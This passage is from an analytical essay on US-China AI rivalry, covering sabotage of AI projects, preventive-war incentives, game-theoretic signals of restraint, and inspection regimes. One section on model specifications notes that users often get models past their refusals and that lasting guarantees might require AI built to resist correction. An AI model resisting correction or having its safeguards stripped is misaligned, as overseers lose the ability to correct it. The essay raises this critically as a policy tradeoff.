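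Experts disagree about whether sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyber-attacks would be enough, and cite writers on both sides. Even if a project is easy to disrupt, it may be hard to stop, because the developer can repair the damage and carry on. For example, if each attempt at sabotage had an even chance of success and each success delayed the project by six months, the attacker would need 10 successes, or about 20 attempts, to delay it by five years. If each attempt also carried a 5 percent risk of starting a war, the risk over 20 attempts would be about 64 percent. If each success instead caused a two-year delay, the attacker would need only about five attempts, and the risk would be about 23 percent.

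This example probably overstates how well sabotage works, because the victim would learn from each attempt and improve its defences. But a delay may be more useful than its length suggests if the two governments use the time to negotiate.

To limit escalation, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities and making the steps of escalation clear in advance. Remote sites would reduce civilian deaths, but a missile strike anywhere on American or Chinese territory would still be an act of war, and the government attacked would be under great pressure to respond.

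Covert sabotage is less provocative, since the victim may blame its own equipment. But it is also a poor deterrent, because a government that does not know its project was sabotaged has no reason to slow down. An attacker that reveals the sabotage to make its threat clear loses the protection of secrecy. Hidden attacks can also mislead governments about their own strength. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

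### What China would have to believe

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), makes the case for MAIM easier to test by restating it as three claims that lead to two conclusions. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The paper reviews the reasons to believe or doubt each claim. The first claim is about what China will expect to happen to it.

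That is the right place to start, because MAIM assumes that China would see a threat to its survival and conclude that attacking was the best response. For an attack to make sense to Chinese leaders, they would have to take all of the following seriously:

- The United States may be close to building superintelligence.
- Superintelligence could give it decisive power despite China's nuclear forces.
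- It might use that power to subjugate China, whatever it had promised.
- China might not be able to catch up in time by its own research, by copying or by theft.
- An attack could delay the American project long enough to make a difference.
- The American response would probably be bearable.

China's leaders would not have to be certain of any of these conditions for an attack to seem worthwhile. Suppose they see a 30 percent chance that an American lead will become decisive. If it does, they see a 60 percent chance that China will fail to catch up first, and if China fails, a 50 percent chance that the United States will subjugate it. The overall chance of subjugation is 9 percent. An attack with an even chance of stopping the American project would cut that to 4.5 percent. Assuming nuclear retaliation would be as bad as subjugation, the attack would be worthwhile only if it raised the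 risk of retaliation by less than 4.5 percentage points.

If clear evidence of an intelligence explosion raises the first figure from 30 to 90 percent, the danger becomes 27 percent and the acceptable increase in risk becomes 13.5 percentage points. A cyber-attack might well add less risk than that, but an air strike on the United States would probably add more.

The fourth belief is especially doubtful. Mueller points out that China may prefer to be a fast follower, which would let American companies bear the cost of finding out what works. Attacking American developers would then be self-defeating, because it would disrupt the projects China was learning from. This reason for restraint would weaken if American companies kept their best models to themselves.

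It is also unclear how much Chinese leaders care about AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is moving up the government's list of priorities. However, unlike developers in Silicon Valley, China's AI developers do not yet treat AGI as their central goal, and they might never do so. Rendall and colleagues likewise see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. American policy has not consistently followed that story, since the United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chip sales, for example by allowing some exports of Nvidia's H200 to China.

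A lack of interest in AGI makes a Chinese attack less likely for now, because a government that does not expect AGI to transform the balance of power has no reason to start a war over it. But if Chinese leaders changed their minds after the American lead had grown large, they might have little time to catch up and few options besides sabotage.

### An American report on attacking China's AI

The CNAS report also looks at the question from the American side. Its lead author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama White House. He considers what the United States and China might do if AGI were imminent or already existed, but does not forecast when it will arrive.

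Stokes expects AGI to affect the balance of power through economic growth, influence over information, new weapons, loss of control and domestic politics. He stresses that a country that built AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. He then examines the two countries' choices in four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, only one has it, and both have it. He notes that these phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it. A plan to attack just before a rival built AGI would then be very hard to carry out.

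TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him on the means of attack. One option is to sabotage "the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyber-attack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The last is to attack with missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to escalation. He also suggests that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, though he notes that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organised to gather technological secrets.

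The options for acting against "the leading state" would also be open to China if the United States were ahead. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres to protect itself, and how anyone would verify that a country had AGI. If the United States treats a rival's AGI as grounds for attack, it cannot easily deny that its own AGI would give China the same grounds.

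Stokes mainly worries that China might make a surprise breakthrough. In that case, he writes, the United States should consider extreme measures, including strikes on data centres before China has developed AGI. CNAS formally recommends "a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene". At an online event in September 2026, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

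Press coverage focused on the bombing, which Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and TechRadar both put in their headlines. Running a scenario exercise is far short of deciding to attack, and the exercise could just as easily convince officials that an attack would be a disaster. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, still warned that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, and called it the height of recklessness to attack data centres because of how China might use them in future.

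The reaction in China was angrier. The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper controlled by the Communist Party, wrote that using armed force against civilian infrastructure would be indistinguishable from terrorism. It stressed the think tank's ties to the American government and suggested that the report's more extreme ideas could enter official policy. It also misread Stokes, who had said that studying the details of AGI would help officials "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", as earlier officials had done with nuclear weapons. The newspaper took this as an admission that he had aimed to influence policy from the start.

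A newspaper commentary is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do. The Global Times says that China "will not let this fantasy succeed" and that the danger between nuclear powers needs no explanation, but it threatens no particular response. The commentary still illustrates the difficulty of studying an attack without alarming a rival. American officials may regard a scenario exercise as prudent preparation for an unlikely event, but Chinese officials cannot see its conclusions and may reasonably take it as a sign that the United States is considering an attack.

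### The leader's motive to attack

Most writers on MAIM imagine an attack by the country that is behind in AI, but the country ahead may also want to attack, to stop its rival from catching up. Burdette and Demelash address this case when they also ask whether states might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves.

During the consolidation phase the leader is strong but not yet secure. If it expects its rival to catch up, it is the declining state in the formal models, even though it is ahead. Suppose its lead in AI gives it an 80 percent chance of winning a war now, and it expects this to fall to 50 percent next period. With the other figures from the earlier worked example (*D* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2), attacking now is worth 6.40 to the leader and the best peace is worth 4.60. A small lead would not make attacking the better choice. If the leader's chance of winning were 55 percent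 and would fall to 50, attacking would be worth 4.40, less than the same peace.

Nuclear weapons also change this result. If retaliation would leave the leader another 5 units worse off, the leader should attack only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 36 percent. The United States did not attack between 1945 and 1949, even though no other country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

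The state that is behind in the AI race fears that its rival's lead will become permanent, while the leading state fears that its lead will disappear. At most one of them would have a reason to attack if they agreed about what would happen, but both might if they disagreed.

Suppose the leader now has a 70 percent chance of winning a war. The leader expects that chance to fall to 50 percent, while the follower expects the leader's chance to rise to 90 percent.

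| Forecast for the leader's chance of winning | Leader: attack now / best peace | Follower: attack now / best peace |
|---|---|---|
| Each side expects the outcome it fears | 5.60 / 4.60 | 2.40 / 1.72 |
| Both sides think the two outcomes equally likely | 5.60 / 6.04 | 2.40 / 3.16 |

Both countries would do better to attack in the first row, but neither would in the second, because the possible gains and losses cancel out. Shared uncertainty about AI may therefore be safer than confident pessimism on both sides. Knowing each other's expectations would help, although either government might exaggerate its fears to win concessions.

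If the leader didn't want a full-scale war, it could use sabotage to slow the follower down, and it might do this more easily than the follower could if its lead in AI had improved its cyber capabilities. The recommended CNAS exercise would cover such a case, because its subject is how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, whether or not the United States already had it. But a leader whose advantage was growing would have little reason to risk an attack, and it might preserve its lead through export controls or better protection against theft.

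Some Americans have openly described what a state could do with a large lead in AI. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that superintelligence would probably let a state "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". He also wanted the United States to be far enough ahead that it could give up some of its lead to work on safety.

Rendall and colleagues question this plan. As they read it, the United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and then either frighten China into accepting an American safety regime or disarm it and overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe, so it might not use a lead to pursue safety.

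Even a leader that did care about safety might be tempted to attack. If it slowed down to test its systems while its rival kept going, its lead would shrink. It could then present sabotage of the rival's project as a way to gain time for safety work, and might sincerely believe this. To the rival, the attack would look the same as a bid for dominance.

All these motives depend on the belief that the first state to build AGI will gain a great deal and keep it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) at RAND argue that an all-out race driven by that belief poses serious risks to American national security.

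## Ways to make restraint credible

A rival that trusted the leading state not to abuse its lead would have much less reason to attack. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a decision by the United States not to threaten another country's survival, even if it has AI that would make this easy. They argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest, because a war with a near-equal would harm it badly even if it won. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other ways to avoid such a war, not that it is the best one.

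Two difficulties affect almost all the proposed ways to make restraint credible. The first, the "power shift problem", is that a state gains more from breaking a promise as it grows stronger. Losing a trillion dollars would matter a great deal to the American government today, but perhaps not to a government whose AI had multiplied its economy. The second, the "type shift problem", is that intentions change. A president who sincerely rejects conquest will leave office, and rivals may expect even the same president to want more as dominance comes within reach.

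### The price of breaking a promise

Patell and Guest adapt a signalling game from Fearon's work on how states show they are willing to fight. The leading state is either restrained, meaning it gains nothing from dominating others, or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader promises restraint, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and then keeps or breaks its promise.

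Suppose an aggressive leader gains 10 by exploiting its advantage and 0 by keeping its promise. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 3, the leader still gains 7 by breaking it, so it will. If the penalty is 12, the leader loses 2 by breaking the promise, so it will keep it. At exactly 10 the leader is indifferent, and Patell and Guest assume that it keeps its word. A penalty therefore works if it is at least as large as the gain. Political scientists call this kind of signal "tying hands". The penalty applies only if the state breaks its promise, so an honest state can accept an enormous one without losing anything.

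The rival learns nothing about the leader's intentions from such a promise, because an aggressive leader also wants to avoid a preventive war and so makes the same promise as a restrained one. If the penalty for breaking the promise is 3, the rival has to rely on what it already believed. If it would lose 4 from a war and 20 from subjugation, it should attack when it sees more than a one-in-five chance that the leader is aggressive. If the penalty is 10 or more, the leader's intentions no longer matter.

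Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive leader might refuse to make the promise if it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that the rival will catch up. If war lowers the leader's payoff by 4, the penalty must be at least 14 for this to happen. The refusal would show that the leader is aggressive, but the rival would then attack, so the information would not prevent war.

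A state can also try to prove its good intentions by paying a sunk cost, an upfront cost it cannot recover whatever it does later. Suppose the signal costs 3. A restrained leader will pay this to avoid a war that would cost it 4. An aggressive leader will pay it too, because it avoids the same war and later takes 10. Costly signals normally work because honest senders are willing to pay more for them than dishonest ones. Here a restrained leader will pay at most 4 while an aggressive one will pay up to 14, so raising the price does not help.

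Patell and Guest take two further kinds of signal from Quek. Installment costs are future costs that a state must pay whatever it does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are paid at the start, but the state can recover them through its later conduct. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, which signals a willingness to fight because it is expensive to build but saves lives if the state goes to war. To signal restraint, a state would need to pay a deposit that it gets back by not attacking.

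The table gives the leader's payoffs when each kind of signal costs 12 and the rival does not attack.

| Kind of signal | Leader keeps its promise | Aggressive leader breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | 0 | −2 |
| Sunk cost | −12 | −2 |
| Installment cost | −12 | −2 |
| Reducible cost | 0 | −2 |

With sunk and installment costs, an aggressive leader's payoff is always 10 higher if it breaks its promise, however large the costs it has incurred. Only tying hands and reducible costs change what it wants to do.

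A dominant state might also escape the penalty, which makes it hard to rely on reputation. If an aggressive leader saw a four-in-five chance of escaping, a penalty of 50 would deter them no more than a certain penalty of 10. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if their country gains from it, and other governments would have little power to punish a dominant state. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment in which concern for reputation did make assurances credible, but they doubt that it would be enough here. They think some penalty would remain, because a country might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one.

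To allow for changing intentions, they add a chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The rival should hold back only if this chance is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from subjugation, which is 20 percent with the figures above. But they assume that any leader who turns aggressive is certain to break the promise. A penalty of 12 would stop that leader too, as long as it still stood to gain only 10. The United States would therefore have to set a penalty large enough to deter the most aggressive future president, not just the current one.

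### Rules for AI systems and for presidents

A model specification is a developer's description of how its AI should behave. American developers could write into theirs a respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. If every American system reliably refused to help subjugate a country, the US government could not use AI to do it. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee" because it removes the option instead of penalizing it.

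Nobody yet knows how to build such a system. Users often get models to do things their developers have forbidden, and anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can remove its refusals cheaply. A government set on domination could probably obtain the weights. The guarantee would have to cover whatever the AI invents, since a system that refused to plan an invasion might still design a better drone engine. It would also have to cover later systems that the AI helps build. To make the guarantee last, developers might have to create AI that resists correction, even though being able to correct AI is an important protection against accidents. Someone could also use the same methods to entrench much worse principles.

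Developers could instead put limits into the chips. Researchers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms that would keep a chip from running certain kinds of AI. A president could not remove these limits as easily as a line of text, at least until factories produced enough chips without them. But the designers said in 2025 that the technology might take several years to develop. The limits also have the same weakness as the specifications, because an AI without obviously dangerous abilities could still do research that leads to new weapons.

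Changes to American law would be easier to make. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who starts hostilities without Congress's approval must report them within 48 hours and end them within 60 days. Successive administrations have interpreted this narrowly, arguing that the 2011 air strikes on Libya did not amount to "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest suggest a law that would make the president consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. Its wording would matter a great deal, because an AI-run cyber-attack might involve no soldiers and be over in hours. A 2014 bill, for example, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Congress could also tighten the rules on covert action, which now let a president inform only eight congressional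 leaders in extraordinary circumstances.

These laws would probably not stop a president who was close to dominating the world and had the support of Congress. The laws might be more useful earlier, because having to consult more people makes it harder for a president to prepare an attack in secret. Patell and Guest also suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more information about secret AI weapons programmes. They warn that such steps could backfire by convincing rivals that new weapons are close.

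### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe three measures that are more speculative. These would put the penalty, or the weapons themselves, beyond the government's control. They think the United States would be very unlikely to accept any of them today.

One way to make restraint credible is escrow, in which a third party holds valuable assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its promise. If the third party had to return them after ten years, an aggressive government could wait ten years and then attack. To avoid this, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. Because the United States would benefit from the chips while they were abroad, the host would never have to return them, and it could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone.

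Escrow would work in the signalling game only if losing the chips lowered an aggressive government's payoff by at least 10 at the moment it considered breaking its promise. The loss might be too small if the government had stockpiled chips at home or had already used its AI to design the weapons it wanted. A dominant state might also take the chips back by force. It would then have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, before the host could destroy the chips, and Patell and Guest argue that this would be harder than attacking the rival alone. Escrow looks most useful in the consolidation phase, while the leader still needs every chip it has.

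Another way to make restraint credible is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest take the idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed it in the 1980s. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain individual officers, not the government. Rivals would need to inspect the shields and be sure that the United States had few other weapons. The shields would also need to recognise an attack reliably, even though their owner could fake one to unlock them and an enemy could hide a real one to keep them locked.

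A simpler rule would be easier to trust. A missile could disable itself whenever it entered a rival's airspace, which would only require tracking its own location. But such a missile could not retaliate against that rival, so the United States would want to keep other missiles for deterrence, and it could use those to strike first.

Lastly, sensors that detected an American first strike could trigger an automatic penalty, such as cutting off power to important military data centres. Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so no country could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, but they were acting against a much weaker state. An aggressive American government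 would override an automatic penalty if it could, but without an override, a false alarm or a forged signal might disable the country's defences during a crisis.

Patell and Guest say that China may already have a cruder version of this penalty, because its hackers have gained access to critical American infrastructure. China might trust this access more than any device the United States had built, since China could use it without American cooperation.

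No single measure looks sufficient, but Patell and Guest hope that several together might be. They point out that restraint may only have to last until the rival catches up. Three measures that each independently halved the chance of subjugation would reduce it from 40 percent to 5 percent. But the measures would probably not be independent, because a government able and willing to seize its chips back by force could surely also repeal a law or retrain a model.

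### Changing the shift in power

Governments could instead try to prevent any state from becoming dominant. In the formal models, a smaller or slower shift in power makes peace easier even if the declining state doesn't believe the rising state's promises.

The most direct way is to keep the two sides' AI capabilities balanced. The leader could slow down or help its rival catch up, or both could install the same limits on their chips. Supporters of MAIM would instead keep the balance by threatening sabotage. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends this threat as an effort to maintain "some balance of power" against a rival that wants total dominance. A balance that both sides agreed to would be less dangerous, but the leader would have to give up an advantage it may regard as its best protection.

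Sharing the benefits of AI would be easier to accept, and a rival that expected cheap medicines or a share of the profits would have less to gain from an attack. But the leader could stop sharing once it was dominant. It could also cut off access to an AI system that runs on its own computers. If the leader instead handed over a copy of the system, it could not take the copy back, so the rival would not have to trust the leader to keep sharing. But this is also the most dangerous form of sharing, because the rival could use the copy to develop weapons.

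Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues discuss such rewards. Brundage would give countries that follow safety standards early access to commercial products and some technical knowledge, and cut off chip supplies to countries that cheat. Mueller advises making benefits continuous but conditional on good behaviour. Either approach lets the leader discipline the country receiving the benefits, but in a commitment problem the leader's own future conduct is in doubt.

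Joint development could give both countries the same capabilities at the same time, and each would have people inside the project who could see a breakthrough coming. Mueller mentions collaboration between American and Chinese companies as one possibility. He adds that even an international project without China might reassure Beijing, if Chinese leaders expected American allies to have a moderating influence. But the country that hosted the data centres could expel its partners near the end of the project, and any partner could use what it had learned in a secret project at home. Dividing the chips and the model's weights between countries might reduce the risk of expulsion, but not the risk of secret projects.

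### Inspection and the "dead zone"

The two governments could also agree to limit how fast or how far they develop AI, if each could tell whether the other was complying. In early 2026, Patell and Guest described the technology for checking claims about AI systems as "relatively nascent". Inspectors would have to establish that the systems they know about comply with the agreement and that no others exist.

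Brundage thinks inspection is feasible because advanced AI depends on specialised chips. Only a few companies make the best chips and the machines that produce them, and large data centres need so much construction and power that they are easy to notice. Each chip can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could add up the capacity of a country's chips, subtract the work its developers could account for, and see how much "dark compute" was left. If the remainder were small enough, the country could not have trained a very large model in secret.

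The share of a country's computing power that can safely go unexplained depends on the size of its total. If the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China, an unexplained 5 percent of the American total would equal 80 percent of China's total, while an unexplained 5 percent of China's total would equal only about 0.3 percent of the American total. China would therefore need far more accurate inspections of the United States than the United States would need of China.

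Brundage accepts that a count of chips does not show who is using them, what they are doing or how good the algorithms are. External signs will probably not distinguish civilian from military work either. He suggests combining the count with independent audits of the software and with hardware that can certify facts about a model without revealing the rest of it. Governments could begin by visiting each other's laboratories and giving notice of major releases. He considers all this feasible for the most advanced systems but not for the many smaller ones. Past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, so he wants governments to start now.

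Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who also contributed to the collection, are much more pessimistic. They argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Nuclear technology occupies a few specialised sites, so inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's other weapons. To inspect AI properly, they might need to see algorithms, training data and how the armed forces use them. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that governments will reject any inspection thorough enough to be useful, because it would expose too many military and commercial secrets.

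One proposal is to make military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI in general. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to carry a cryptographic mark, run on special hardware or give reasons for their decisions that people can check. Governments have made technologies easier to tell apart before, sometimes without meaning to. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, but still launched space rockets from above ground.

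Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join an AI cartel for access to government contracts and to avoid exclusion from valuable markets. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. An AI cartel might well attract companies for similar reasons, but it would not necessarily reassure a rival about a future shift in power.

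Vaynman and Volpe accept in a footnote that the cartel is possible only if nobody can gain a large advantage by cheating or keep a lead secret for long, and if reaching AGI first would not let a state eliminate its adversaries. Under those conditions, states would have little reason for preventive attack anyway. The rules also might not cover a general system built for scientific research, because it was not military, even though it could transform the balance of power.

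Their objection to inspection is strongest against an agreement that restricts military AI but not civilian AI. Inspectors would not have to tell the two apart if the agreement limited the computing power used to train any model. Brundage's approach is therefore more promising for slowing a shift in power, but such a limit would also hold back medicine and business, and it would have to tighten as algorithms improved. The United States and China agreed to a dialogue in 2026, but they are far from letting inspectors count their chips.

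### Protection, threats and reassurance

A leader that cannot make its promises credible may still be able to prevent an attack. Mueller groups the options into three strategies, which he calls "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward".

Protection includes hiding facilities, strengthening them against attack, building spare capacity and spreading the work over many sites. These measures do not depend on trust, but they are expensive from the start, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. They also take time, so a rival that saw them under way might attack before they were complete. Mueller's first strategy also allows striking the rival's offensive forces before it can use them, though he warns that this could start a major war.

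Threats of retaliation would cost less, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. They would probably discourage a large missile attack, but they would be less convincing against minor sabotage and useless against an attacker that expected to remain unidentified. Mueller therefore thinks better ways to trace attacks are clearly worth having. He also recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for it in a war. The American government would give up almost nothing by doing this, but AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate to attract investors.

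Some of these measures conflict. Mueller notes that a state cannot maximise both "protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure". If the United States left its data centres exposed so that China could punish it for breaking a promise, this would raise the penalty for an aggressive American government in the signalling game, but it would also make an immediate attack easier for China. Exposure would make war less likely only if it reassured China more than it tempted China to attack.

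Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, suggests nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would make their intentions and capabilities more transparent. He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. They would be a starting point for further agreements, combined with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience. Both data centres and the rest of society would need to be resilient, including power supplies, computer security and disaster recovery.

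Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different speeds in different fields, so neither country would face a moment at which it had to attack or accept defeat. If he is right, the commitment problem will be fairly mild and the promises of restraint he proposes may hold. But those promises would bind only the state that might attack, not the leading state whose future conduct it fears. If one country suddenly came close to dominance, the other would have a strong reason to break its promise. Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change both sides' behaviour.

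Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of promises. They want the United States to protect its AI industry from disruption and develop ways to counter an enemy's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it. It is inspired by developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

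A government could build countermeasures without believing anything its rival said. Good countermeasures reduce what the rival could gain by force, and so reduce the shift in power. Like hiding and dispersing nuclear forces, they would help only if they kept up with advances in AI, and some of them would alarm the other side. The United States might build a missile defence to protect itself against a Chinese breakthrough, for example, but China could reasonably see it as preparation for a first strike.
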